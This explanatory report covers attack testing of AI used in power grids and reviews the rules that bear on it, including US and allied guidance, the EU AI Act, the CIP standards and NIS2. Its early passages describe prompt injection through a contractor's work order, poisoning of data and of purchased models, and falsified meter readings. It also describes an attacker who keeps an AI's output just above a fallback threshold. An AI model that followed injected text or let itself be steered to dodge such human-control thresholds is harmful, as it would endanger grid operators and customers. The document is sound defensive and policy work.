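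Prompt injection illustrates the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat everything in the form as data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection completely.

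He recommends conventional safeguards that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. When a model reads text from an outsider, it should have no more privileges than that outsider. An assistant reading a contractor's work order could then request a switching operation but not carry one out. He also advises logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. He suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable.

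Specific repairs are still worth making, such as the retraining that protected Chung and Zhang's voltage controllers against the attacks used in that training. Sinha and colleagues propose recording the class of flaw separately from each specific attack. Conventional security similarly catalogues types of weakness in CWE and individual flaws in CVE. The town's utility could mark the 20% attack on one meter as resolved while keeping false flow readings on its list of open risks.

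Disclosure also becomes harder. With the relays, GE could release new firmware before the details became public. If an AI flaw has no patch, utilities need time to add limits and fallbacks, and each may have to design its own. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties, especially for open-source models. Interim advice like that from CyTRICS would help protect utilities during a long delay if it reached them before publication.

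Until recently, people who found an AI flaw had no common place to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but the systems collected different information and used incompatible categories. AI developers said they needed to know the model's version and how and where the user had accessed it, but most forms covered only the model's name or left the rest to free text.

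Their own system, FLARE-AI, produces one standard report that the sender can pass to several developers, incident databases and coordination centres. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that one recipient is the university's CERT Coordination Center, which can assign a CVE number and contact other affected vendors. This could help when many products use the same language model. FLARE-AI covers AI in general, so a utility receiving a report still has to work out what the flaw could do to its power lines and customers.

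## Which laws, standards and guidance call for such tests?

None of the main rules for energy companies in North America and the European Union explicitly requires a simulated attack on an AI system. The binding laws either require a result, such as resilience against attacks, or prescribe security tests meant for computers in general. Voluntary documents come closer, but they let the company decide what kind of attacker to simulate and what counts as passing. In the table, the CIP standards are reliability rules for the North American power system, and NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive.

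| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it cover AI in energy? | Does it require an attack test? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of US and allied agencies | Nobody | Yes | Recommends regular red teaming | Published December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI | Strict duties only for some safety components | Requires tests and resilience, but no particular attack | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
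| CIP standards | Owners and operators of the bulk power system | Not by name | Vulnerability assessments | In force |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large companies, including energy | Only as a defensive tool | No | In force through national laws |
| EU network code on cybersecurity | Companies important to cross-border electricity flows | Not by name | Exercises every three years | In force, with duties phased in |
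| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Nobody | Neural networks in general | No, it uses mathematical proof | Published 2023 |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Nobody | AI in general | Security tests of an unspecified kind | Published 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | AI in general | No particular attack | Energy-related profile unfinished |

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote their guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies first ask them to consider whether an established technology would do the job. In its summary of the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) advises adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

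An operator who goes ahead should test in stages. The first tests run on dedicated test equipment, where low-fidelity set-ups allow quick repetition. Virtualised controllers (software copies of industrial controllers) save time when the physical effects don't need modelling. As the AI matures, the operator moves to more realistic equipment outside the working plant, including hardware-in-the-loop. The AI should enter the plant only after these stages, and testing continues there. The agencies don't specify how much testing is enough or which result should stop an AI from moving to the next stage.

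The guidance mentions red teaming in only one line, in an example about monitoring a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything. It says the operator should regularly evaluate the AI's functions, look for vulnerabilities and test its resilience. It doesn't specify how often to test, which attacker to simulate or how to measure harm. It recommends adding poisoning and adversarial inputs to threat models and using MITRE's ATLAS together with ATT&CK, but it mentions only the part of ATT&CK on business networks, not the one on industrial control systems.

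Another example in the guidance shows how easily a buyer can overlook attacks. A fictional company wants an AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and requires protected data and few false alarms. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the AI to miss a failure, and none of the company's criteria measures how the AI performs on false data.

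The agencies are firmer about human control, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They want operators to limit AI control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should trigger human intervention when an AI changes control logic. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant.

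Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. Their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. A simulated intrusion can test whether such a threshold works against an attacker who keeps the AI's output just good enough to avoid triggering it.

The guidance asks operators to demand several things from suppliers:

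- details of every AI function in a product, a list of its software components and the place where its models run
- a warning if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- clear limits on the use of the operator's data, including for training
- where possible, operation without a constant internet connection
- control over when AI functions are on or off

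Operators should also ask how the supplier tests its product and obtain proof of regular security audits if they don't carry out their own. The suggested contract terms don't include a right to attack the product in a test, a right the town's utility needed to check its supplier's updates. All of this is voluntary, so a supplier can refuse, and a small utility may have no other supplier.

### When the EU AI Act treats energy AI as high-risk

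The EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, applies directly in all member states. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating or water supply.

The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the company that develops or sells the AI, determines the purpose. An AI that only optimises performance, automates work or assists users does not have such a purpose, but it could still qualify if its failure were dangerous.

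According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system is high-risk only if the company using it is also a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate directive on resilience. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. A utility doesn't have to tell a supplier that it is a critical entity, but it can include the high-risk requirements in the purchase contract.

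The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of where the boundary lies.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Warns the control centre of coming outages | No | One precaution among several |
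| Forecasts demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Monitors grid communications for intruders | No | Serves only cybersecurity |
| Predicts maintenance needs of gas pipelines | No | Safety systems work independently |

The first two systems could be the same product described differently, so a supplier might avoid the high-risk duties through its choice of description. The Commission argues that a false outage warning causes no outage, but this leaves out an attacker who suppresses a true warning. The Commission also places imbalance forecasts outside the high-risk category, though it concedes that a bad one can affect grid stability and lead to malfunctions in the electricity supply. In the microgrid example, a wrong forecast was enough to leave customers without power.

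None of the electricity examples is a reinforcement learning agent that regulates voltage or switches lines by itself. Such an agent could count as high-risk if its failure endangered people or equipment. An AI that only recommends switching is harder to classify. Tjhay and colleagues call congestion management a high-risk task and designed their measures for the Act's conformity assessments. Under the draft guidelines, however, an assistant for this task might not count as high-risk.

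The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ended in June 2026, before the new definition became law. As of early December, no final version appears to be public.

### What the Act demands against attacks

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk AI must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. It must also resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of these kinds:

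- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of pretrained components, which would include a backdoor in a purchased model
- inputs designed to make the model err, as in an evasion attack
- attacks on confidentiality, such as attempts to reconstruct training data

The same duty covers flaws in the model itself. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but an injected instruction could count as an input designed to make the model make a mistake.

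*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an attacker from changes with other causes, such as operating data that differ from the training data. An intrusion simulation separates the two in the same way, with attack runs and random-fault runs. A provider that tested only random faults would have evidence of meeting the duty on errors but little evidence of meeting the duty on attacks.

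Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it, against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. But the Act doesn't specify how strong a simulated attack should be or how much harm is acceptable. Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tjhay and colleagues criticise this gap and propose their robustness and resilience measures to fill it.

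Article 15 doesn't specify how large a manipulation to test, so two suppliers could report opposite results for the same AI. Before the repair, the AI controlling the microgrid's battery kept enough energy for the evening as long as an attacker lowered the meter readings by no more than about 4%. With a 10% change, customers went without 140 kWh. A supplier that tested changes of up to 4% could report that the AI had withstood every attack, while another that tested 10% would have to report a failure.

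Checklists don't guarantee rigorous tests. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, asks whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, but a provider can answer yes after a weak test.

The Act is more explicit about the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Article 55 requires the developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. An operator's AI assistant may be built on such a model, but the developer may not have tested that model on work orders or switching commands.

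The provider of an electricity AI normally checks its own compliance and signs the declaration, without an outside examiner. Of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently appear in the scheme for outside assessment bodies. Providers can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, if their declaration under that law covers the same requirements.

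### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity and gas supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. A company that sells an AI for grid safety in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet have to meet Article 15.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised for a law. A provider that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. The others were still in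 development, so providers had no official method for showing that an AI can withstand an attack.

Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk AI before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is less clear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. The adversarial training experiments showed that retraining can alter an AI controller's behaviour under attack as much as a new design would.

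### Security rules for the grid

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada for companies that own or operate the bulk power system, mainly high-voltage lines, large power plants and their control centres. In the United States, violations can cost more than a million dollars a day. The standards do not cover most local distribution grids, including most microgrids.

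The strictest requirements apply to computers whose failure or misuse could harm the bulk system within 15 minutes. An AI that controls voltage in a transmission control centre could meet this condition. An AI that forecasts the next day's demand might not, even though its errors can leave the operator short of reserves the following evening.

The CIP-010 standard requires companies to assess the vulnerabilities of their more important systems at least every 15 months, though a review on paper can be enough. The most important control centres also need an active assessment at least every 36 months, usually in a test environment that resembles the real one. This typically checks for open network connections and known software flaws. The standard doesn't require companies to falsify a model's input and measure the resulting overload. Before changing the software of these control centres, companies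 must test whether the change weakens their security controls, but a retrained model may not count as a change if the software version stays the same.

Other CIP standards require drills for incident response and recovery. A utility could include a deceived AI in a drill but isn't required to. The CIP standards approved by 2025 don't mention AI.

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to energy companies through national laws, though most small firms are exempt. Covered companies must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and have procedures for assessing whether their measures work. Authorities can order audits and security scans. The directive's introduction mentions AI as a technology that can improve a company's defences, but the directive does not specify a test for attacks on the AI itself.

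The EU's network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, is more specific to electricity and applies to companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border power flows. Those in the most critical group must hold an exercise with a simulated cyberattack every three years. No other binding European energy rule comes closer to requiring an intrusion simulation. Like NIS2, the code sets no separate test for AI models. A company could meet the requirement with a scenario about stolen passwords and a shutdown of the control centre's computers, without testing how its AI responds to false measurements.

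### Standards written for office computing

According to CISA and its partners, current international AI standards broadly assume that the AI runs in an ordinary information technology environment. Office staff can disconnect a compromised server and restore it overnight, but a server on a grid may be regulating voltage at the time. Grid equipment can also be old, lack standard data formats and need a response within a strict time limit. A grid security test therefore has to continue until it shows what happens to the power supply, whereas a test designed for an office may end when the testers corrupt a document.

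The agencies add that AI may not meet industrial plants' strict safety certifications, and that its decisions can be hard to trace in an audit. They still list several AI security documents from ETSI, a European standards body, and advise operators to check how well the documents suit their plant.

ETSI TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI in general. It calls on developers to test the security of models and systems before release, and on the organisation running the AI to test again before deployment. It also recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. A utility could use these provisions in a contract, but would itself have to specify the attacks, the grid model and the permitted harm. ETSI reissued the requirements as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026, but this did not make them compulsory.

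ISO/IEC 24029-2 takes a different approach. This international standard describes formal methods, which prove how a neural network behaves for every input within a given range. One property it defines is stability, which for a decision f can be written as

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε

This means no change of up to ε in the input x alters the decision. Unlike an attack search, a proof rules out every harmful input within the limit. For the microgrid, the proof takes only simple arithmetic. The forecast is proportional to the average reading, so if every reading is within 10% of the truth, the forecast can't fall below 540 kW. Proofs for a neural network with many layers require much more computing, and approximations can leave the result inconclusive.

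Tjhay and colleagues point out that the standard mainly suits models that classify data or predict a number, and that it lacks performance metrics for the properties it defines. Stability is also a poor measure of a controller's safety, because an attack can change many decisions and do little damage, as in the battery tests, or change few and do a lot. The standard also includes reachability, which is whether a system can reach a given state. This is closer to what an operator needs, since the state could be a blackout, but testing it requires a model of the grid as well as the AI.

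In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations a general process for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. The joint guidance recommends consulting such a framework before AI is introduced into a plant. In 2026, NIST began preparing a version for critical infrastructure, but it does not appear to have published a finished one. A separate NIST draft from December 2025, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI in all sectors.

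### Should attack tests be compulsory?

The main argument for binding tests is that customers suffer much of the harm from a power cut but can't inspect the AI themselves. A legal duty to test would give every buyer the same minimum evidence, including small utilities with little bargaining power. It would also make it harder for suppliers to test only against weak attackers or to publish only favourable results.

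The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is a precedent from finance. Since January 2025, it has required certain financial firms, which their supervisors select, to undergo attack tests at least every three years. In these tests, red teams imitate real attackers on live systems. The act shows that a law can require attack tests without listing every attack in advance. A similar test on live grid controls could cut off customers' power, so an energy rule would have to allow tests in laboratories and on digital twins.

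Supporters of voluntary tests can point to the lack of an agreed method. If lawmakers prescribe a fixed set of attacks, suppliers will train their models to withstand those attacks. Good results may then be a poor guide to how the models handle new attacks, as Lee and colleagues' control-room tests suggested. Laws are also slow to change. A compulsory test could use money that a utility would otherwise spend on a second meter or a better fallback.

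Cost is the other main objection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates by placing excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo calls the July amendment mostly cosmetic because it bought time without solving the underlying problem. The EU itself cited higher compliance costs, caused partly by missing standards, as a reason for the delay. Heavy duties could also encourage suppliers to describe a product as advisory to keep it out of the high-risk category, even if operators rely on it heavily.

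These objections apply most to a law that prescribes particular attacks, and less to one that requires a test and a standard report but leaves the method open. The report could state the attacker's limits, the harm to the power supply and the pass mark. Regulators could apply the requirement only to AI that sends commands or filters alarms, where an error can reach the grid before anyone checks it. CIP-010 already does something similar for ordinary computers, setting how often companies must assess vulnerabilities but leaving them much of the choice of method.

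Such a law would need competent testers. If suppliers assessed their own systems, as they will for electricity under the AI Act, they could still choose a simulated attacker that is easy to withstand. Independent tests would be more credible, but few laboratories have both a realistic test grid and experience in attacking AI. A regulator could begin with the largest control centres and extend the requirement to others as more laboratories become available.

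The voluntary approach depends on companies choosing to run these tests. A year after the joint guidance appeared, there seem to be no public figures on how many utilities have attacked their own AI in a test, or how many suppliers have allowed such tests.
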